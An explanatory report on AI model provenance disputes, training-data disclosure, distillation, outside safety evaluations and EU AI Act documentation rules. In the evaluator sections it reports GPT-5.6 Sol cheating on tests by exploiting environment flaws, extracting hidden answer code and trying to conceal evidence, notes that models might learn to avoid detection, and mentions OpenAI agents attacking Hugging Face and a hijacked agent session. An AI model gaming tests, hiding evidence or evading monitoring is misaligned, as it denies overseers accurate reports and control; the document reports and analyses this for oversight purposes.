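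Ai2 introduced a test suite for base models with Olmo 3 and used it again for Olmicro. The suite covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, but not safety. This is reasonable because base models have not yet had safety training, but people who build on them have to run their own safety tests.

For now, fully open models are less worrying mainly because they are weak, and anyone who wants to misuse a model can already get a stronger open-weight one. This argument will become less convincing if fully open models catch up.

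## Models built on other models: downloads and a South Korean dispute

Many developers build on an existing model instead of training their own, because it costs far less. The new model keeps much of what the original learned, and its makers can't document what the original developer never disclosed. AI Singapore, which built a model on Apertus, knows what data Apertus was trained on because the Swiss team that developed it published the data. A company that builds on Qwen or DeepSeek doesn't know what data those models were trained on, and its customers may not know which model the product is built on. In January 2026, the origin of two models became a national controversy in South Korea.

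### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean government lends chips and provides data to companies developing "sovereign" AI models. Five teams took part in the first round: LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage. DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that the science ministry wanted domestic models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining. A fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify, however well it performed.

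Upstage entered Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights. On 1 January, Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Ko compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are learned multipliers in a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko found 96.8% similarity in certain sections.

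Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched online at the same time. Chief executive Sung Hoon Kim presented training logs and checkpoints, and DigitalToday reported Kim's answers to the main claims:

- **LayerNorm:** These weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and they tend to be similar even in unrelated models.
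- **Vocabulary:** Solar Open has 196,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the other model about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's, while models of the same family usually share more than 70%.
- **Code:** Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the credit.

Kim was right about LayerNorm, but some of the other answers are weaker. Kim also argued that because LayerNorm weights make up a tiny share of the model, the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's claim did not require comparing the other weights. The vocabulary figure also depends on the choice of denominator, since the shared tokens are 53% of the other model's vocabulary.

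Ko apologised on 3 January for going public before checking the result further. Sionic AI also published a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains what was wrong with the first one.

### Why 0.99 can mean nothing

Ko had used cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The score is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

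LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so the arrows point in roughly the same direction whatever the models learn. Suppose models A and B each have four such weights:

- A: 0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1
- B: 0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1

The products add up to 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00. Each arrow's squared length is 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.04 ≈ 0.99. The score is nearly perfect only because all the weights are close to 1.

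Subtracting each model's average, which is 1, leaves the pattern that the model learned:

- A: −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1
- B: −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1

Now the products are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0, so the two patterns are uncorrelated. If a third model were a slightly changed copy of A, with values of 0.91, 1.09, 0.9 and 1.1, its correlation with A would still be above 0.99 after this step.

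Sionic AI made the same correction with the real models. The similarity between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air fell from a cosine of 0.99 to a correlation of about 0.01. The correlation was about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT, which is derived from GLM, and about 0.02 between GLM and Phi, an unrelated model. These comparisons make the result convincing because they show that the corrected test can recognise a derived model. The first analysis did not include such a baseline.

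### What evidence would settle the question?

Training records are better evidence than a comparison of finished models. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and predicts text very badly, while one that starts from GLM's weights predicts well from the first step. Training logs record this difference, but a company could invent a log. Checkpoints saved during training are much harder to fake. An examiner can test whether each checkpoint matches the performance recorded in the log, and compare the earliest ones with the suspected source.

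With the training data and code, the examiner can also resume training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. Gensyn designed its small model so that outsiders could do this exactly. A developer can also train a model from random weights on text generated by another company's model. Checkpoints may not show this kind of dependence, but data records would.

Upstage's session was therefore the right kind of response, although showing records to an audience for an afternoon provides weaker evidence than letting an independent examiner test them. The open weights partly made up for this. Kevin Ko, a machine learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao, also concluded that Solar Open did not derive from GLM.

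When there are no training records, researchers can look for a "fingerprint" in the models' weights. Comparing the weights directly fails if someone shuffles the units within a layer, which changes the position of the weights but not the model's behaviour. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a method that squares all the weights in a matrix, adds them up and takes the square root. It does this for each layer and compares the resulting sequences. Shuffling doesn't change these numbers, though unrelated models could also have similar ones.

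A closed model requires a test that uses only its output. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models' most probable next words. A randomly chosen pair of related models gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unrelated pair about 86% of the time. The test is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but too unreliable to justify disqualifying a company from a government programme.

### Naver's vision encoder

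The dispute over Naver Cloud's model concerned its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers the language model can process. *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver had admitted using an encoder from Alibaba, and that an analysis had found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two sets of weights. Solar Open and GLM had nearly the same score, but Naver's component did come from the Chinese model.

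The ministry announced on 15 January that it was dropping two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, although it had planned to eliminate only one. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, while the five teams averaged 79.7. The ministry did not publish the other teams' scores, to avoid harming the companies.

Naver failed the originality requirement. In a briefing translated by Inven Global in *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said Naver's technical report showed that the company had used an existing open model's weights for its video and audio encoders. The ministry accepted that outside encoders are common, but objected that Naver had kept these "frozen", meaning it had not trained them further.

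NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) conflicts with part of this account. It says the vision encoder's architecture comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, but that the encoder remained "unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn about Korean text and landmarks. The ministry may have meant a report on another Naver model, since this one describes no audio encoder.

Further training might not have been enough. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the vice minister said that a team using open-source components had to clear the weights completely and retrain with its own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but its explanation came too late for the evaluation. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that Naver accepted the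 decision and would not try to rejoin. In June, Naver presented its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

The ministry found that the other teams' technical reports met its requirements. Experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited outside work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect the result. The ministry promised more detailed rules, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

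Such rules could help, because "from scratch" is hard to apply to a modern model. Naver, for example, also built the program that filtered its Korean training text on a small Qwen model. The filter influenced what Naver's model learned, even though none of the small model's weights ended up in it. A strict rule could also discourage disclosure, since the ministry cited Naver's own report against it. But keeping quiet would have been risky, because anyone could compare the published weights. Money Today (2026) reported that user ratings were the main deciding factor in the second round, in August, when only 5 points separated first place from fourth.

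### Downloads and disclosure

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of which open models people use. It covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To reduce the effect of automated programs, it counts at most one download per user per day. Many of its results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because software often fetches old models that nobody is really using.

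Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, passing US developers, who had 15.8%, for the first time. The lead is small, and more than half of the downloads were of models by unaffiliated users or international groups, which the study doesn't assign to a country. Many of these models are adaptations of company models. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads, which is most of China's share.

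Longpre and colleagues also paid annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which made up about half of all downloads. The table shows the share of downloads by what developers disclosed about training data.

| Training data | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
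| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

In 2025, for the first time, models with undisclosed data had more downloads than models with available data. The rise of Chinese models can't explain most of this change, because over half of the fall in available data had happened by 2023. People also began downloading different kinds of models. At first they mostly downloaded small models for searching and classifying text, but image and text generators later became more popular. The figures therefore don't show that individual developers became more secretive, but people who download a model today are much less likely to be able to inspect its data.

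China's lead has since grown. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and found that China overtook the US in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads (942 million of them for Qwen), US models had 723 million and European models had 163 million.

These totals aren't comparable with the earlier percentages because Lambert and Brand left out image generators and counted repeated downloads. Counting repeated downloads favours small models that automated systems fetch repeatedly. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia. The count can also miss heavy use, since a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of people.

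New models built on existing ones are a better measure of who depends on whom. The share built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, almost all of it from Qwen. In the Stanford index, Alibaba earned no points for risks or safeguards in its Qwen 3 model. Anyone who fine-tunes that model therefore starts with little safety information from Alibaba, as do thousands of other projects. Lambert and Brand could count only models whose makers had tagged the original model on Hugging Face, so the figures omit undeclared copies.

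### When the information is in another document

Even if the original developer disclosed something, people who build on the model may not find it. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for information on 20 ethical topics, such as privacy, licences, wages and emissions, in the documentation of 26 models that can write code. For each topic, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions about a document, starting with whether it mentioned the topic and ending with whether it gave evidence that a reader could check. The score was the number of consecutive yeses. The language model's scores exactly matched human scores about three-quarters of the time.

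The model cards averaged 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the items had no evidence at all. The researchers then added the other documents that each card referred to:

| Documents included | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model card only | 1.77 |
| Also the developer's documents listed in the card's metadata | 2.58 |
| Also the developer's documents linked in the card's text | 2.71 |
| Also documents by other organisations | 2.82 |

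With all 77 documents, the share of items without evidence fell to 34%. For example, none of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for emissions, but several technical papers gave figures. Following references also reversed the trend in large changes between consecutive releases. The cards alone showed 14 declines in disclosure and 7 improvements, while the full set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements.

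Even with the extra documents, most models had no evidence on wages or working conditions, and the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code didn't rise. The scores measure only how specific a disclosure is, so StarCoder's paper got full marks on wages for reporting that data workers earned $7.30 an hour, regardless of whether that pay was fair.

Some references led to information about the wrong model:

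- StarCoder2's 15-billion-weight model got full marks for emissions from a paper that gave figures only for its two smaller versions.
- Links from two older Qwen coding models led to pages that now describe Qwen3.
- A tag for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 pointed to a paper on an earlier DeepSeek model.
- Code Llama's card gave emissions of 65.3 tonnes for nine models, while its paper gave 228.55 tonnes for twelve.

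These errors barely changed the averages, but they matter to anyone who needs a fact about a particular model. Training data is especially easy to lose track of. The documentation for six of the models trained to follow instructions listed datasets, but for five of them it listed only post-training data. For four of those five, the researchers found the pretraining data by going back through one to three earlier models. The documentation for the fifth, an IBM Granite model, listed that same model as its base.

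### Training on another model's answers

Distillation is harder to trace than copied weights, because the two models can have different architectures and no weights in common. The comparison that cleared Solar Open of copying GLM's weights could not have ruled out distillation. The best evidence is often in the records of the company whose model was distilled, which outsiders can't see.

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies partly from internet addresses and data about the requests. Outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts without the underlying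 records.

The figures also don't show how much the Chinese models benefited. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. The exchanges could still matter a lot in post-training, where DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for R1.

DeepSeek replied to the earlier accusation that V3 may have picked up OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages, which is plausible. A model that sounds like ChatGPT, or even identifies itself as ChatGPT, wasn't necessarily trained on answers obtained through secret accounts. But DeepSeek gave this reply before Anthropic made its accusation, and it doesn't address that accusation.

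Fear of distillation also affects how much of a model's reasoning users can see. OpenAI has hidden the full chain of thought since its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. The dispute with DeepSeek came later, after R1's release, and gave OpenAI another reason to continue. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in 2025. R1 shows its reasoning in full, and its licence allows others to train on it.

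Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence. Anthropic reported that some of the suspicious requests asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Hiding the reasoning also deprives legitimate users, including safety testers, of a way to check how a model reached its answer.

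## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Companies that hide a model's reasoning from customers sometimes show it to evaluators. In June 2026, OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its write-up before publication. With an open-weight model, evaluators can download the files, run any test they like and publish the results without asking anyone, but the developer's internal records stay private.

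### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability, and CAISI published the results on 23 July (CAISI, 2026). The publication mentions no agreement with Moonshot. Because the weights were not yet due, the evaluators used a hosted version, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests.

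One test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
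| Tasks with the most severe kind of exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well, since one success is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker.

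The evaluators tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, so the table compares the models' full capabilities rather than what an attacker could get out of each product. A malicious user would face filters on the US models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its scores are close to what that user would get.

Outsiders can't switch off filters that run on a company's servers, so the US half of the comparison required the companies' help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the two institutes as voluntary. It also reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, and later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. CAISI could combine them with another attack to take over the agent's session about half the time.

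Evaluators can't tell from test scores alone why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Claude, which Anthropic's filters would have kept mostly free of advanced hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of this kind of distillation. But a developer can also leave hacking material out on purpose, as Tencent did with Hy4. Evaluators would need Moonshot's training records to know which explanation is right.

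Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, so other researchers can repeat the public part of the evaluation. METR has also tested open models on its own initiative. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, including 3 with no company involvement, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models. METR published its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, six months before DeepSeek published its own safety results.

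### What OpenAI showed METR

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual filters), the raw chain of thought and a setup guide. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier study of several companies. METR did all its testing through an API.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

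| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the conclusion was only partly independent. METR had also relied on OpenAI's statements in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made the evaluators more confident that their measurements were not misleading.

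METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to conceal evidence. But if a later model showed less misbehaviour, METR could not tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. Telling the difference would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the company would check the write-up only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions because of this check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Such an understanding may work well between organisations on good terms, but it gives the public little protection when a finding is seriously damaging.

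### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low, and METR reviews the arguments. For the first report, in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version that included five non-public passages. An evaluator who has read the passages withheld from the public can at least tell the public whether they matter.

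METR has also published its disagreements with developers. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

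In August, Anthropic produced another risk report, and METR reviewed two sections of it under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After the company's feedback, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions.

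The other review drew on much more evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing text. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

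METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on about 11 weeks of data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR gave Anthropic a full version of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

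Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is stronger here than for most training secrets because the report was specifically about what speeds up AI development. But that reason doesn't help readers judge how firm the estimate is. METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and that it might have missed obstacles that would slow progress.

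Still, Anthropic let METR publish the finding that its August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This is good evidence that the company did not redact every unwelcome conclusion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also compares companies. It describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risks from AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR could not have done this study by downloading a model's weights, because the main question was whether the companies could catch their own agents misbehaving.

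### Evaluators with a desk at the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to study the private information and share their reasoned conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools.

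METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

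The exception for architecture could matter a great deal. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra raised a question about architecture that only OpenAI could answer. If a similar question arose at Anthropic, METR might know the answer but be able to publish only its opinion.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News describes a three-tier system in which middle-tier evaluators get less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. According to McCandlish, METR's heavily redacted November assessment was a separate project that began well before the new terms, so it does not show how they work in practice.

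### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators working inside a company also depend on employees to answer their questions. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Tomek Korbak was the main technical contact for the investigation. In early October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

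OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company added that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, but gave no details.

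The three dispute this, and each described being given a different reason:

- **Korbak** was told that the problem was "the way I communicated with METR", with no specifics and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job, and attributed the dismissal to months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.
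- **Balesni** was told that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and denied it.
- **Wang** was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang said the access had once been necessary for work, and that the IT department had not removed it when asked.

The last two accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

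The two sides may partly be describing the same events. Korbak's contact with METR could have been part of the job and still have broken OpenAI's rules in some way. Wang's account also fits OpenAI's statement to NPR that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. But OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether dismissal was a reasonable response. Korbak had also publicly defended OpenAI over Astra's reduced monitorability, which makes it harder to see Korbak simply as an opponent of the company but doesn't show why it acted.

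In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, objects that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. He thinks a better test is another of the letter's requests, that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

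METR was still publishing results from its work with OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October, it announced the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. The testing may have begun before the dismissals, so the announcement is little evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff now talk to evaluators.

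### Conditions for a credible report

A reader deciding how far to trust an outside evaluation can check who paid for it, what the evaluators saw, who controlled publication, and whether the evaluators risked legal trouble for doing honest work.

| | Independent of the developer's money | Deep access | Right to publish | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Yes | Model only | Apparently unrestricted | Government bodies |
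| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly | Unfiltered model and its reasoning, but not internal systems | OpenAI could block some conclusions | Permission to test, with a duty of secrecy |
| METR on Anthropic's research, November | Mostly | Internal data and interviews | Broad redactions, which METR could disclose | Permission to test, with limits on disclosure |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Mostly | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, narrow redactions | Agreed right to publish, for METR only |

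**Payment.** METR accepts no fees for these evaluations. It is funded by donations and received about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But companies give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research, and they could stop. Concordia AI took a fee from DeepSeek, though the amount was agreed in advance. Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but they can have other interests. CAISI, for example, is part of the US government, which wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

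With a model's weights, evaluators can run retraining tests that an API doesn't allow, but the weights don't show what happened during training or how the developer's own staff use the model. METR's access at Anthropic is much better than a download for answering those questions, but it also makes the evaluator a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, and believes no sensitive information was lost. Such risks give companies a fair reason to control where their secrets are stored, but not to veto an evaluator's conclusions.

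**Publication.** The right to disclose a redaction is a useful minimum because it lets evaluators tell readers that something is missing. A veto is worse than even heavy redaction, because if a company blocks a whole report, the public may never learn that it exists.

**Legal protection.** A company can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing its models in good faith. Such a promise is often called a safe harbour. METR's agreements give it permission to test, but they don't cover unaffiliated researchers, who may break a closed model's terms of use by looking for dangerous behaviour. Researchers who use open weights have no account to lose but still have to follow the licence. Protections for evaluators don't extend to employees who help with an investigation. Clear written rules on what employees may share would reduce their risk and make it easier to tell a real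 leak from a pretext for punishing them.

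## European Union rules on model documentation

METR can study Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed to it. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act gives a regulator a legal right to much of this kind of information. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, about which most companies in the Stanford index disclosed very little.

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for what the Stanford index calls foundation models. They apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

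### Who receives what

| Information | Legal basis | Who must provide it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Article 53(1)(d) | All developers | The public |
| Technical documentation | Article 53(1)(a) | All developers, except for exempt open-source models | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Article 53(1)(b) | The same developers | Those companies |
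| Risk assessments and incident reports | Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Mainly the AI Office |

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current legal text of the AI Act's documentation rules, which require developers to describe how they trained and tested a model. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of this technical documentation, including the architecture, number of weights, training compute and energy use. The AI Office can therefore request the figures that OpenAI has kept from the public since GPT-4, and could ask how GPT-6 Astra's architecture works. But officials have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public would not see the answers. Companies that build on a model get a shorter set of information, enough to understand its capabilities and limitations.

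Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its total training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out the developer's extra duties, which include trying to make the model misbehave in tests, reducing the risks found, maintaining good cybersecurity and promptly reporting serious incidents.

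Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of technical documentation if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

DeepSeek used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro, only 3% below the threshold, and that figure excludes post-training. If post-training took more than 0.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company presumably has to give the AI Office full documentation and a risk assessment. Otherwise it may not have to provide either, although the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

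### Which dates moved

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The three dates for general-purpose models stayed the same:

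- **2 August 2025:** The duties began for new models.
- **2 August 2026:** The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers.
- **2 August 2027:** Models that were on the market before August 2025 have to comply.

Before the amendment, WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* gave the same three dates. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, confirms that the AI Office's full powers still began on 2 August 2026. Developers therefore had legal duties for the first year but could not be fined. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

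### The Code of Practice

The Act is fairly general about what a developer must write down. A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, gives more detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code can show they comply with the Act by following it. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in another adequate way.

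The Code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, with fields such as the model's size, licence, training process, data and energy use. The form specifies which items are for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information but doesn't require it.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before such a model goes on sale, the developer normally has to send the AI Office a model report, which describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The report is much like a system card but goes to a regulator. Developers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. Publishing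 a long system card is still mostly voluntary under the EU rules.

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias and others | None |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | None | None |
| Not on the list | Meta | Swiss AI Initiative, among others | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and all others |

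Meta publicly refused to sign the Code, saying it set Europe "down the wrong path", and xAI called the parts it rejected "overreach", as TechInformed reports. Both companies must still publish a summary of their training data, because rejecting the Code doesn't remove any legal duty.

### Grading the training-data summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for developers' public summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), with support from Mozilla. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish the summaries began, they found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Google and OpenAI told journalists that they were still working out the requirements.

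They did find four summaries from smaller developers and a similar file from Microsoft. To grade these documents, they divided the Commission's template into 242 checks, each worth zero, half or full marks, and gave important questions more weight. Each document received one overall grade for transparency, or how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information was, and another for usefulness, or how easily people could find and understand it.

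| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

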